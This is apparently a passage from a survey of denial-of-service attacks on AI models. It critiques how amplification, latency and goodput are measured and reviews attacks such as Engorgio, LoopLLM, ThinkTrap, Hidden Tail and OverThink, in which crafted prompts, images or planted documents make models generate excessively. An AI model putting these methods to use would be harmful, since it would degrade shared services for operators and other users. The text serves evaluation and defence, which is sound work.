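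Averaging such ratios across requests can overstate an attack's effect, because it gives the most weight to requests that needed the least work to begin with. Suppose an attack lengthens one answer from 10 tokens to 1,000 and leaves another at 1,000. The two ratios are 100 and 1, so their average is 50.5. Total output rises from 1,010 tokens to 2,000, so the server does only about twice as much work.

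Counting successes can be even more misleading. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list one such measure, the percentage of altered inputs that raise latency at all. An attack that slowed every answer by 1% would score 100% on this measure.

### Which requests count as ordinary

Many attacking prompts have no original, because the attacker wrote them from scratch. Gu and colleagues then compare the prompt with a set of ordinary requests:

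amplification factor = *M*(attacking request) ÷ median of *M* over the matched ordinary requests

The ordinary requests should run on the same model and hardware as the attacking request, with the same generation settings, batch size and number of simultaneous users. They should also resemble it in task and size. The evaluator has to choose them before seeing the results, and must not select them by the quantity the attack tries to increase. If all the ordinary requests had 4,000-token answers, for example, a 4,000-token attack would appear to have no effect.

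Gu and colleagues also warn against treating repeated measurements as new evidence. Timing the same prompt 100 times shows how much the clock readings vary, but it still tests only one prompt. If the median in the denominator is zero, the ratio is undefined and the evaluator should report the absolute change. The evaluator should also be cautious when the denominator is very small, because a trivial delay can then produce a huge ratio.

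The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of attack. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of prompt under the same conditions. One of its attacks, EOGen, repeatedly mutates short strings of English words and keeps those that produce the longest answers. On the small model Phi-3-mini, EOGen's prompts produced 5.1 times as many tokens as ordinary instructions, 2.7 times as many as random words, and 1.4 times as many as prompts that simply asked the model never to stop. On DeepSeek-Coder, EOGen did no better than random words.

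Random words are a useful second baseline because comparing the attack with them shows how much of its effect comes from the search. The comparison with ordinary instructions matters more to the operator because it measures how much extra work the attack causes.

The size of the measured effect also depends on which statistic is used. With EOGen on Phi-3-mini, the median latency was 8.4 times as high as with ordinary instructions, the mean 6.1 times and the 95th percentile 5.2 times. The slowest answers took about 332 seconds in both groups, so comparing only the maximums would show no effect.

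### The over-generation factor and the stall rate

Manu and colleagues report their results mainly as an over-generation factor, which divides the length of the answer by the model's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once. They also report a stall rate, the share of runs that reach the output limit without an end-of-sequence token. Their stronger attack, RL-GOAL, trains a small network to write prompts that lengthen the answer. They ran it 1,000 times on each of four models and compared it with the same set-up without the added text:

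| Model | Over-generation factor, ordinary | Over-generation factor, attacked | Amplification factor (tokens) | Stall rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 5.6 | 28.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 5.6 | 0.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 4.1 | 46.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.9 | 0.3% |

Llama 2 13B Chat's answers grew from an average of 369 tokens to 2,055, the same 5.6-fold increase as on Llama 2 7B. Manu and colleagues describe the 13B model as comparatively robust, which is true by the over-generation factor, but an operator who had planned capacity around the normal length of answers would need the same multiple of that capacity for either model. Phi-3-mini has the highest over-generation factor partly because its ordinary answers were already long.

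The over-generation factor therefore measures how long the answers are, not how much the attack lengthened them. It also depends on the size of the context window. An answer of 8,342 tokens, the average for Llama 2 7B under attack, is about twice that model's 4,096-token window but only 7% of a 128,000-token window. On a service that stops once the prompt and answer fill the window, the factor can't exceed 1.

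### Engorgio and LoopLLM

Dong and colleagues designed Engorgio for an attacker who has a copy of the model, which is realistic when a service runs an openly available one. The attack searches for a short prompt that makes the end-of-sequence token unlikely throughout the answer. They compared it with 100 ordinary prompts, explicit requests for a longer answer, sponge examples, and LLMEffiChecker, an earlier attack that makes small changes to existing text. They measured the average length of the answers and the share that reached the length limit.

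On most of the models, at least 84% of the Engorgio answers reached the length limit. According to the paper's summary, answers became roughly 2 to 13 times longer. The increase was only 1.25-fold on LLaMA-2-7B, because 69% of its answers to ordinary prompts already reached the limit. That model has not had the further training that teaches chatbots to stop after answering.

The results also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. For the chat models, the main results used a low temperature of 0.1. When Dong and colleagues raised it to 0.7, the average answer from one model, StableLM, fell from 1,022 tokens to 514, and only a third of answers reached the limit. Most answers at such settings were either short or as long as the limit allowed, so few were close to the average.

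Dong and colleagues then tried Engorgio on a service they had set up on rented cloud GPUs. They tested 1 attacker among 10 users, 3 among 30 and 5 among 100, and compared each test with a run without attackers. The model took about as long to process each ordinary user's request as it did without attackers, but those users waited much longer in the queue, and the number of requests completed per minute fell close to zero. This is stronger evidence than a token count because it measures delays for real requests on a shared server. However, ordinary users who wanted very long answers might have caused a similar queue. A third run with such users in place of the attackers would have shown how much the crafted prompts added.

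LoopLLM instead gets long answers by making the model repeat itself. Li and colleagues found that once a model starts repeating itself, it becomes more and more likely to continue, so they searched for text that starts a loop. When they had access to the model, the better version of the attack made answers reach the length limit for at least 90% of prompts on seven of the twelve open models tested. The attack was much weaker against commercial models that they could not inspect. The longest average answers there were 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 341 for ordinary prompts, and 894 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 437.

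Attacks often perform worse when other researchers test them. Dong and colleagues reported that Engorgio raised the average length of output from the chat model Vicuna from 313 tokens to 789, but when Li and colleagues tested it on the same model, the average rose only from 233 to 285. Li and colleagues suspect that the chat format weakened the attack, but Dong and colleagues had also used the models' own formats, so this may not fully explain the difference. In the Chatter Attack tests, Engorgio lengthened answers to school maths problems by a factor of 1.3 on DeepSeek-R1 and 3.4 on gpt-oss-20b. An operator can't assume that a published factor will hold for another service, even one that runs the same model.

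### How the output limit caps the factor

An attack that keeps the model generating until it reaches the output limit can't do any better, however clever it is. For tokens, the amplification factor therefore has a ceiling:

largest possible factor = output limit ÷ ordinary length

If an ordinary answer has 250 tokens and the limit is 4,000, an attack can lengthen the answer by a factor of at most 16. If the operator raises the limit to 16,000, the maximum factor rises to 64. The same prompt might reach the limit both times, and its score would quadruple although the attack had not improved. As Gu and colleagues point out, the headline number for such attacks mostly reflects a setting of the service.

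The published results follow this pattern closely. In the table, the limit for Dong and colleagues' tests covers the prompt and the answer together.

| Test | Limit (tokens) | Ordinary length | Length under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 4.1 |
| Dong and colleagues, Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3 1B | 1,024 | 294 | 1,024 | 3.5 |
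| Li and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 2,048 | 309 | 1,930 | 6.2 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 353 | 3,892 | 11.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | 8,192 | 298 | 7,439 | 25.0 |

The two rows for Samantha, a chat model, show the same attack on the same weights. Quadrupling the limit tripled the factor, which produced the 13-fold figure in the Engorgio paper's summary. LoopLLM's lowest factor in the table is on Llama 3 1B, the only model on which it succeeded with every prompt.

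To separate the attack from the setting, an evaluator can calculate how much of the available room the attack used. The creators of SlowFormer, the patch attack on vision models, did this for the number of operations. For text, the same idea gives:

share of headroom used = (length under attack − ordinary length) ÷ (limit − ordinary length)

For Samantha, the share is 90% at the lower limit and 96% at the higher one, so Engorgio was only slightly more effective at the higher limit, far from three times as effective. An operator needs both the share and the factor, because the factor describes how much extra work the service has to do.

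The maximum increase in energy differs from the maximum increase in tokens. The test by Vellaisamy and colleagues with 4,000-token prompts implies a fixed energy of about 1,100 joules for the batch of 16 requests, plus about 9.4 joules for each generation step. If those values held for longer answers, a 16-fold increase in length, from 250 tokens to 4,000, would multiply the energy by about 11, and a 64-fold increase, to 16,000, would multiply it by about 44. The actual multiples would be higher because later steps use more energy.

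### Output divided by the attacker's prompt

Some researchers divide the length of the answer by the length of the attacker's prompt. A 20-token prompt that produces a 4,000-token answer then scores 200. But an ordinary 20-token question with a 250-token answer scores 12.5, so the attack made the answer only 16 times as long. The attacker could also double the score by halving the prompt, even if the answer stayed the same length. The ReasoningBomb attack has a reported ratio of 286.7 on this measure, although it produced only six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries.

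The ratio does describe how little text the attacker has to send. That mattered in older network attacks, where bandwidth was often the attacker's scarce resource. Someone typing into a chatbot is unlikely to run short of bandwidth, and puts far more effort into finding a prompt that works and into failed attempts.

### What the attack costs the attacker

Gu and colleagues distinguish the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and they count failed attempts as well. Put together, these give:

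cost per success = (development cost ÷ number of successes) + (cost per attempt ÷ success rate)

Developing an attack can take little compute per request if the attacker can reuse the result. Dong and colleagues needed about 165 seconds on one H100 GPU to find an Engorgio prompt for LLaMA-7B, which is less than 0.2 seconds per request over 1,000 successful requests. Reuse on a different model is less dependable. On the chat model Koala, whose ordinary answers averaged 358 tokens, a prompt made for LLaMA-7B produced 504 tokens on average, while one made for Vicuna produced 989. RL-GOAL takes far more compute to develop, because the network that writes the prompts has to learn from many long answers generated by the target model.

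Failed attempts affect both the number of prompts an attacker must send and the average length of the answers. Suppose a prompt reaches a 4,000-token limit in a quarter of attempts and otherwise gets an ordinary 250-token answer. The attacker needs four attempts on average for each success. The average answer has about 1,190 tokens, which is 4.75 times the ordinary length. Counting only the successes would give a factor of 16.

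Definitions of success can hide such failures. Li and colleagues tried each LoopLLM prompt 16 times and counted it as successful if more than an eighth of the answers reached the limit, so three out of 16 were enough. A 90% success rate therefore means that 90% of prompts met this standard, even if fewer than 90% of requests ran to the limit. On the open models, the high average lengths suggest that most attempts did work. On DeepSeek-V3, where 43% of prompts succeeded and the average length was less than half the limit, an attacker would have to pay for many ordinary answers.

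Comparing the attacker's resource use with the victim's requires a common unit, such as money or computing time. Gu and colleagues found that few studies use one. One exception is the study of DeepSloth, an attack on image classifiers that can stop early when they are confident. In a test that split the classifier between a small device and the cloud, the attacker took about 2 milliseconds to alter each image, and average latency on one set of images rose from 0.5 milliseconds to about 11. Latency therefore rose about 22-fold, but each millisecond of the attacker's computation added only about 5 milliseconds of delay.

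## When a costly request becomes a slow or failed service

How much an attack disrupts a service depends on the system around the model: what share of the normal response time the attacked part takes up, and how much spare time and capacity the service has. An attack can therefore multiply the work behind a request by hundreds and hardly delay the answer, while one that only doubles the work can halt a busy service.

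### From one stage to the whole response

Suppose an ordinary response takes time *T*, and one stage of the work, such as generating the answer, accounts for a fraction *f* of it. An attack multiplies the time for that stage by *A* and leaves the rest alone. The attacked stage now takes *AfT* and the rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*, so the total is:

time under attack = *T* × [1 + *f*(*A* − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the end-to-end factor. Gu and colleagues use it in their survey to work out when an attack makes a system miss a deadline *D*. Setting the total above *D* and solving for *A* gives:

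*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) ÷ *f*

Suppose a service normally answers in 2 seconds and must answer within 10. If the attacked stage takes 80% of the normal time, the attack must slow that stage more than 6-fold to make the service miss its deadline. If the stage takes only 10%, the attack must slow it more than 41-fold.

The output limit may rule out such a factor. With the 4,000-token limit in the earlier example, the factor couldn't exceed 16. If time grows in proportion to length, a 16-fold increase is more than enough when *f* is 0.8, but when *f* is 0.1, the answer still arrives after 5 seconds.

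The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them. If two stages run in parallel, slowing the faster one adds no delay until it takes longer than the other.

SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, makes the car's software detect objects that aren't there. The tracking stage, which matches objects from one video frame to the next, then has far more to match. According to the survey, SlowTrack slowed tracking by a factor of 453.8 on average, but the whole camera pipeline by only 28.4. Putting both averages into the formula suggests that tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's time. The tracking slowdown also varies with the set-up. In a later test on a small Nvidia computer for vehicles, tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.9 milliseconds, or about 43-fold. In a driving simulator, the smaller slowdown of the whole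 pipeline was still enough to cause crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

Groundswell, another attack in the survey, can be harmless or serious depending on whether it delays the response past a deadline. It floods an object detector with candidate boxes, the regions of the picture that might contain an object. The strongest version raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the response time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, past the 30-millisecond deadline the researchers chose. A milder version produced 13,000 boxes, more than 100 times the normal number, but the response took 24 milliseconds and met the deadline.

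### Similar delays, very different factors

Many AI services chain several models together, and the output of the first determines which of the others run. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attacked five such pipelines by altering images so that an object detector reported large numbers of whichever object triggered the most compute-intensive later model. The table shows four of the pipelines. The last column counts arithmetic operations, the paper's main measure of work.

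| Pipeline | Normal time (s) | Time under attack (s) | Added time (s) | Latency factor | Operations factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway surveillance | 0.022 | 5.796 | 5.8 | 263 | 2,408 |
| Wildlife monitoring | 0.021 | 8.803 | 8.8 | 419 | 2,028 |
| Smart-home alerts | 5.740 | 11.672 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 870 |
| Missing-child alerts | 5.044 | 24.743 | 19.7 | 4.9 | 622 |

The attack added almost the same number of seconds to the expressway and smart-home pipelines, but it multiplied latency by 263 in the first and by 2 in the second. The smart-home pipeline normally takes 5.7 seconds, mostly in its final language model, so the attacked stages account for only a small share of its normal latency. Of the four pipelines, the missing-child pipeline had the longest added delay but the second-smallest latency ratio. An evaluator should therefore report the added delay in seconds alongside the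 ratio.

Li and colleagues argue that users of the smart-home system would notice only a few seconds' delay while computation grew by two to three orders of magnitude. Their own figures make that increase doubtful. They list 3.25 billion operations for a normal smart-home run, but the language model they name has 70 billion parameters and needs roughly 140 billion operations to generate one token, so the count must leave the language model out. The attack added about 2,800 billion operations, which is what that model would need for about 20 tokens. Computation for the whole pipeline therefore probably grew much less than 870-fold.

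Attacks that add more operations don't always add more delay, either. On a traffic-monitoring pipeline, filling the picture with phantom people multiplied the operations by 336 and the time by 305. Filling it with phantom cars multiplied the operations by 983, but the time by only 87. The GPU handled the large number-plate jobs efficiently, whereas the many small face-recognition jobs ran mostly one after another.

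These results are for an attacker with full access to the models. When images made on a different detector were reused, latency rose at most 19-fold, and on the missing-child pipeline it fell slightly. The five pipelines also ran with untrained models, so the results are better evidence of how delay spreads through a pipeline than of how a real camera system would behave.

### How a few requests can fill a server

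So far, the attack has affected only the attacked request. To deny service to other people, an attacker has to use up a shared resource.

If a server can generate 100,000 tokens a second and receives 200 ordinary requests a second, each with a 400-token answer, it generates 80,000 tokens a second, or 80% of its capacity. If an attacker adds 5 requests a second with 4,000-token answers, they need another 20,000 tokens a second, which is all the remaining capacity. The attacker's requests make up only 2.4% of the total, and their answers are only 10 times as long as normal.

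A much larger amplification factor can do less harm if requests are infrequent. One request every 10 seconds with a 40,000-token answer has a factor of 100, but it adds only 4,000 tokens a second and raises the load from 80% to 84%. If the server had started at 40%, the original 5 hostile requests a second would have raised its load to only 60%.

Waiting times start to climb well before the server is full. For a simple queue with random arrivals and one request served at a time, the average wait is *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) service times, where *ρ* is the load and a service time is the average time to serve one request. Applied to the example, this gives:

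| Hostile requests per second | Load | Average wait (service times) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 |
| 4 | 96% | 24 |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A language-model server handles many requests at once, so the exact figures don't apply to it, but its waiting times also rise steeply near full capacity. Long answers reduce that capacity by taking up memory and slowing every step, so the server may reach its limit sooner than a token count suggests.

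Once demand exceeds the server's capacity, the delay depends on how long the attack lasts. With 6 hostile requests a second, demand is 104,000 tokens a second, and the backlog grows by 4,000 tokens every second. After ten minutes the backlog reaches 2.4 million tokens, and a new request waits 24 seconds. If the attack then stops, the server has 20,000 tokens a second to spare and needs another two minutes to clear the backlog. An evaluator who stops measuring when the attack ends would miss the delays during those two minutes.

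### What to measure for the other users

The per-request measures of energy, latency and tokens describe the hostile requests. The harm to everybody else shows up in three other places.

The time to first token is the time a request waits in the queue plus the time the model takes to process the prompt. A crowded server lengthens the queue, so ordinary users first notice the delay as a longer wait for the answer to start, even when their prompts are no longer than usual. Crowding can also slow each token after that, which evaluators record as the time per output token.

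Averages can hide a severe delay that affects only some users. If 98 people wait 0.2 seconds and two wait a minute, the mean is 1.4 seconds, even though nobody waited 1.4 seconds. The p99 latency for ordinary users shows the long waits. The evaluator has to exclude the attacker's requests from this figure because they are slow by design.

Goodput is the number of useful requests completed per unit of time. The number of tokens or finished requests can stay high during an attack because the server is still working at full speed. In the example with 6 hostile requests a second, a server that takes requests in order still completes about 192 of the 200 ordinary ones each second. But after a little over four minutes, each ordinary request has waited more than 10 seconds to start. If users give up after 10 seconds, goodput has fallen to zero while throughput has dropped by only 4%. Gu and colleagues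 recommend comparing goodput with that of an ordinary traffic run that has the same mix of requests, arrival pattern and scheduling.

AESOP includes a test in which throughput and goodput diverged. Li and colleagues rebuilt the traffic pipeline with trained models and fed it a steady stream of attacking images. Throughput fell from 0.578 images a second to 0.006, and p99 latency reached 916.6 seconds (about 15 minutes). They then limited how much work could queue between the models. Throughput recovered, but only because the system discarded 96.7% of its detections. Most of these were probably phantoms, since the attack had raised the number of number-plate jobs from 6 to 9,315. We therefore can't tell from the percentage how many real vehicles the system missed, which we would need to know to measure goodput.

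### GateDrain: a factor of two near full capacity

GateDrain, described earlier, is a close real counterpart to the capacity example. The attack makes a small model on a device less confident, so the device passes more images to a larger model in the cloud. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects other users of the same cloud model.

In a simulation, 50 users each sent images at a constant rate of one a second. The cloud model took 27.4 milliseconds per image on an A100 GPU, so it could process about 36.5 images a second. In ordinary use, devices passed about 46% of the images on to the cloud, or 23 a second, which kept the server 63% busy. When half the users attacked, their devices passed on nearly every image, and the total rose to about 36.5 a second, which matched the server's capacity.

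The attack only slightly more than doubles the cloud work per hostile image, and weaker versions leave some capacity free. The last column of this table can be calculated from the request rate and the server's speed.

| What the attacker has | Hostile images passed to the cloud | Load if half the users attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46% | 63% |
| A substitute model only | 69.4% | 79% |
| Knowledge of which images go to the cloud | 88.5% | 92% |
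| Full access to the device's model | 99.9% | 100% |

With full access and random arrivals, p99 latency for ordinary users rose by a factor of 10.46. Gu and colleagues then tried other arrival patterns, such as users sending images in bursts or at fixed intervals. The p99 under attack stayed between 1,643 and 1,737 milliseconds, but without the attack it ranged from 133 to 757 milliseconds because bursts cause queues by themselves. This difference in the baseline made the factor vary from 2.26 to 12.8.

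The p99 stayed steady under attack because the simulated queue held at most 64 requests and rejected any more. At 27.4 milliseconds each, 64 requests take 1.75 seconds, so ordinary users whose requests got in were waiting almost as long as the queue allowed. With a longer queue, the same attack would have produced a larger slowdown factor; with a shorter one, the factor would have been smaller but more requests would have been rejected. The latency figures cover only admitted requests, so an evaluator also needs the rejection rate.

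The processing times were measured on an A100, but the queue was simulated without network delays, and the server processed one image at a time. A server that batched images would probably have had more capacity, in which case half the users would not have filled it.

### Long answers and shared memory

Users of a chatbot share memory as well as processing time. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether attacks that lengthen answers hurt anyone besides the attacker. The tests ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, using vLLM, a popular framework for serving language models.

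In the first test, the server handled 16 requests at a time. Even when 50 to 75% of them were LoopLLM prompts, latency for ordinary users rose by only 3 to 5.7%, and the time to first token hardly changed. The paper also gives the rise as 7 to 8 seconds, which would be about 14%. Continuous batching kept the attacker's long answers from blocking other users' requests.

Wang and colleagues then designed Fill and Squeeze, which targets the framework's handling of memory. The "fill" part uses up the shared key-value cache with long answers, so that new requests have to wait. The "squeeze" part keeps memory close to its limit, which makes the system repeatedly suspend requests and redo their work. The researchers compared it with attacks that pay no attention to the state of the server, while ordinary users sent requests at random times. These are the results for ordinary users of Qwen3:

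| Attack | Mean time to first token (s) | p99 time to first token (s) | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 58.05 | 1,104 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 11.90 | 538 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | 11.05 | 400.13 | 618 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 408.86 | 524 |

Pressure on shared memory did more harm than long answers alone. Engorgio caused no delay here, although it had cut ordinary throughput to nearly zero in its creators' own test on rented GPUs. But the researchers' broader conclusion that existing attacks are "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems is too strong, because a p99 latency of 58 seconds under LoopLLM would be a serious failure for any chatbot.

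The first test probably missed this because memory never ran short. In another of the team's experiments with up to 16 simultaneous requests, cache use never exceeded 9.13%. In the larger comparison, Engorgio caused no suspensions or delay, while LoopLLM and ExtendAttack caused hundreds of suspensions and long waits. Long answers can therefore hurt other users, mainly by filling shared memory.

ExtendAttack, which gives the model long decoding puzzles, is the best test of what the Fill and Squeeze timing adds, because the comparison includes it both with and without that timing. The timing raised the mean wait from 0.85 to 36 seconds on Qwen3 and from 10.6 to 104.5 seconds on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the wait rose only from 13.3 to 16.1 seconds.

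The DeepSeek results also show that the p99 can miss a delay. Under LoopLLM, the mean time to first token was 1.07 seconds, but the p99 was only 0.56 seconds. A mean can exceed the p99 only if a few requests take extremely long, and here the slowest 1% must have waited about 50 seconds or more on average. It therefore helps operators to record the mean and the maximum as well as the p99.

Spare capacity greatly reduced the delays. In a test that imitated the daily pattern of real traffic, with half the requests hostile, the time to first token was 136 milliseconds in a quiet hour and 210 in the busiest one, which few users would notice. Spreading the model over eight GPUs protected the service at low load, but delays rose again with more than about 80 ordinary users. Fill and Squeeze had no effect on the time to first token on Llama 3.1, which ran with a combined limit of 8,192 tokens for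 the prompt and answer.

### ThinkTrap: failure at ten requests a minute

The Fill and Squeeze comparison involved many hostile requests, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *ThinkTrap* that very few can make a service fail. Their attack searches for short prompts that produce very long answers, and the attacker needs to know only the length of each answer. They measured the prompts' answer lengths on commercial models, but tested the effect on a whole service only on servers they had permission to overload.

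On a server with 16 Ascend AI processors, as few as five hostile requests a minute caused severe slowdowns. In the worst cases, throughput fell to 1% of its original level, response latency rose 100-fold, or the service failed completely. In their conference slides, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the rate as 5 to 10 hostile requests a minute and specify that they measured latency as the time to first token.

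One test used a smaller server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards (Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti) and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The researchers sent 100 hostile prompts at a rate of 10 a minute. Each ran for about four minutes, so about 40 were running before the first ones finished. By then they were slowing each other down, and new prompts arrived faster than old ones ended. Memory use on the fullest card rose from at most 4 gigabytes to 8. After the 80th prompt, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

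The server was so small, though, that ordinary use could have overloaded it. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with lower output limits, the service still slowed down significantly with answers capped at 256 tokens. Ten such answers a minute come to at most 43 tokens a second, about the same load as ten ordinary questions a minute with answers of that length. The server also ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library, instead of a framework such as vLLM that is designed to serve many users. The researchers report the time to first token, the rate of token generation and memory use, which don't measure how many ordinary requests succeeded.

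On the server in the capacity example, by contrast, the same attack would raise the load only from 80% to 85%, because ten answers a minute of 32,768 tokens each add about 5,500 tokens a second. Four accounts sending requests at that rate would use all of the server's remaining capacity.

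## Who can inspect the input, and which attacks that leaves

In the server tests, the researchers sent the hostile prompts themselves, so no ordinary user saw one. Other attacks reach the model through a stranger's upload, a web page or the training process, and each route gives different people a chance to notice something wrong.

Stealth therefore depends on who is looking, when they look and what they compare the attack with. A user may see nothing odd about a doctored photograph before uploading it, while the operator can see afterwards in the request log that the reply ran to 2,000 tokens. Someone who has the original photograph can spot a much smaller change than someone who only asks whether the picture looks like a photograph, and someone who just checks the model's answer may never look at the picture. If a paper calls an attack stealthy without giving these details, nobody can test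 the claim.

The table shows who could inspect the input on each delivery route and what the attacker has to do as a result. Many of these people will never inspect it.

| Delivery route | Who could look | What they could check | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own prompt or image | The operator's filters, occasionally a moderator | Whether the request looks acceptable | Follow the service's rules on format and content |
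| An image passed on by an unwitting user | The user | Whether the picture looks normal and the answer makes sense | Keep both presentable |
| A retrieved document | The site's editors and readers, and the user if they open the source | Whether the page reads normally and the answer is right | Get the page retrieved and keep the answer correct |
| A camera scene | Anyone nearby | Whether an object looks out of place | Use something people would ignore, and make it work from different angles |
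| Training data, partial control | Others who handle the data | Whether the samples look normal | Alter few samples, and keep them normal-looking |
| Training, full control | The customer who receives the model | Accuracy, and sometimes energy use | Meet the customer's requirements |
| Altered weights | Whoever maintains the model | Whether the weights match a trusted copy | Keep accuracy up and avoid the comparison |

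### Images the attacker uploads

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in text. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) altered pictures to make such models write far more than usual. Their search for alterations makes the end-of-sequence token less likely at every step. It also makes the model less certain about each token and its text more varied, because a model that keeps to its usual sentence tends to stop where it usually would. They tested four open models on 1,000 pictures from each of two collections. Captions for the altered pictures were on average 7.87 times as long as for the originals in one collection and 8.56 times as long in the other.

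Gao and colleagues put the usual limit on how much the picture can change. They explain that this makes the change hard to detect, but they don't name anyone in their threat model who would be looking for it.

The attacker is the person most likely to see the picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hidden Tail* that earlier attacks of this kind only suit an attacker who is also the user. The long answers contain repeated and irrelevant text, which anyone else would find suspicious. Each picture is also tuned to one question, which an unsuspecting user might never ask. Zhang and colleagues ran the Verbose Images attack on three newer models and had another language model score the answers out of 5. The average score fell from 4.72 to 4.08 on Qwen2.5-VL, from 4.67 to 2.34 on MiMo-VL and from 4.09 to 1.59 on Gemma 3.

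An attacker who uploads the picture doesn't need the pixel limit. Even if a moderator reviewed uploads, the picture would only have to avoid looking suspicious.

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who uploads pictures and sees only the finished answers. The attacker may repaint small patches covering up to 5% of the picture. The attack first tries many patches in different positions and keeps those that produce the longest answers. It then makes the patches fainter while keeping the answers long.

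On four open models, using photographs from MSCOCO, the attack increased latency by 48% to 293% and GPU energy by 41% to 250%. The largest increase was on InternVL3, where the average answer grew from about 244 tokens to 1,022, almost exactly the output limit. The smallest was on BLIP-Large, whose captions gained only about seven tokens. On three commercial services, with at most 500 queries to each, answers grew by 38% to 82% and took 1.82 to 2.29 times as long. These latency figures are less certain than the lengths because delays outside the model may explain part of the increase. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, answers that were 38% longer took 2.29 times as long.

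ChronoPatch increased latency more than Verbose Images in seven of eight combinations of model and image dataset, although it had no access to the model's internals. Xing and colleagues restricted both attacks to the same fraction of the image, but Verbose Images normally changes the whole image. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the pixel limit reduces an attack's effect.

The second stage of ChronoPatch seems to be wasted effort for this attacker. On Qwen3-VL, it reduced the size of the change to the image from 20.0 to 4.5, but took roughly 7,000 more queries. Nobody in the threat model examines the image, but the operator can count the queries. Xing and colleagues also concede that people may still be able to see the patches afterwards.

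Their tests of patch size show that allowing larger patches doesn't always produce a stronger attack. On Qwen3-VL, answers grew by 69% when the patches could cover 1% of the image, by 111% at 3%, and by 88% at 10%. The best possible attack can't be weaker under a looser limit, so the search must have missed it at 10%.

### Images that somebody else uploads

Zhang and colleagues designed Hidden Tail for an attacker who posts pictures online and waits for them to reach a model. A user might upload one with a question, or a search tool might retrieve it. The attacker doesn't know the question in advance, and the user sees both the picture and the answer.

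The attack tries to keep both the input and the displayed answer looking normal. The model first answers the question, then continues with a long run of special tokens, which are control symbols such as the one that marks the start of a message. Chat software usually removes these symbols before displaying the text, so the user sees an ordinary answer and a long delay, which they may blame on the network.

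To make a picture work with many questions, the researchers wrote 60 questions for each of ten photographs. They used 40 in the search and kept 20 for testing. They counted an attempt as successful if the model reached the 2,048-token limit. The table shows how the result on Qwen2.5-VL depended on ε, the largest change allowed.

| Largest change (ε) | Success rate | Time (s) | Tokens generated | Tokens the user sees |
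|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.00 | 2.7 | 80 | 79 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 5.3 | 164 | 163 |
| 16/255 | 0.29 | 24.1 | 748 | 307 |
| 32/255 | 0.44 | 32.8 | 1,008 | 160 |
| 64/255 | 0.72 | 49.4 | 1,543 | 160 |

The attack lost nearly all of its effect when the change to the input was small. At ε = 8/255, no answer reached the length limit, though the average answer still doubled in length. Success rose with every increase in ε, and the reported 19.2-fold increase in length required the largest ε tested.

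These values aren't directly comparable with the usual limit of 8/255 on pixels, because Zhang and colleagues applied ε after the model's software had resized and rescaled the picture. Rescaling usually spreads the values out, so a given ε probably corresponds to a smaller change in the pixels themselves. The zero at 8/255 therefore doesn't prove that the usual pixel limit would stop the attack, though it does show that the result can depend heavily on the chosen limit.

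Zhang and colleagues consider the changes inconspicuous even at 64/255, but they base this on example pictures and did not ask viewers. Most users who find a picture online would have no original to compare it with anyway.

Hiding the input and hiding the output are separate problems. Verbose Images makes changes to the picture that are hard to see, but anyone who reads the rambling answer will notice it. Hidden Tail also hides most of the extra output from the user. The visible part of the answer still grew from 79 tokens to 160 at the largest ε, although its quality score hardly changed. The operator can still count all 1,543 tokens, including those the software removes.

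Posting pictures for other people to submit could bring in far more requests than one attacker could send, though Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many people would use them. They argue that a single malicious user makes no real difference to a large provider. This is plausible if the provider has spare capacity, but ThinkTrap made a small server fail with ten requests a minute. To make the pictures, the attacker needs full access to the target model, and pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL had little effect on other models, including smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

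### Documents the model retrieves

Many chatbots search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the prompt. An attacker can plant text in one of those documents without ever sending a request, so the user's own message is normal.

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated reasoning problems in documents that a model would read. The planted text also gives the model a reason to solve the problem without mentioning it in the answer. The model uses thousands of reasoning tokens on the hidden problem and then answers the user's question. Kumar and colleagues point out that users want a correct answer and may have no interest in inspecting the source or the model's reasoning, which providers often hide.

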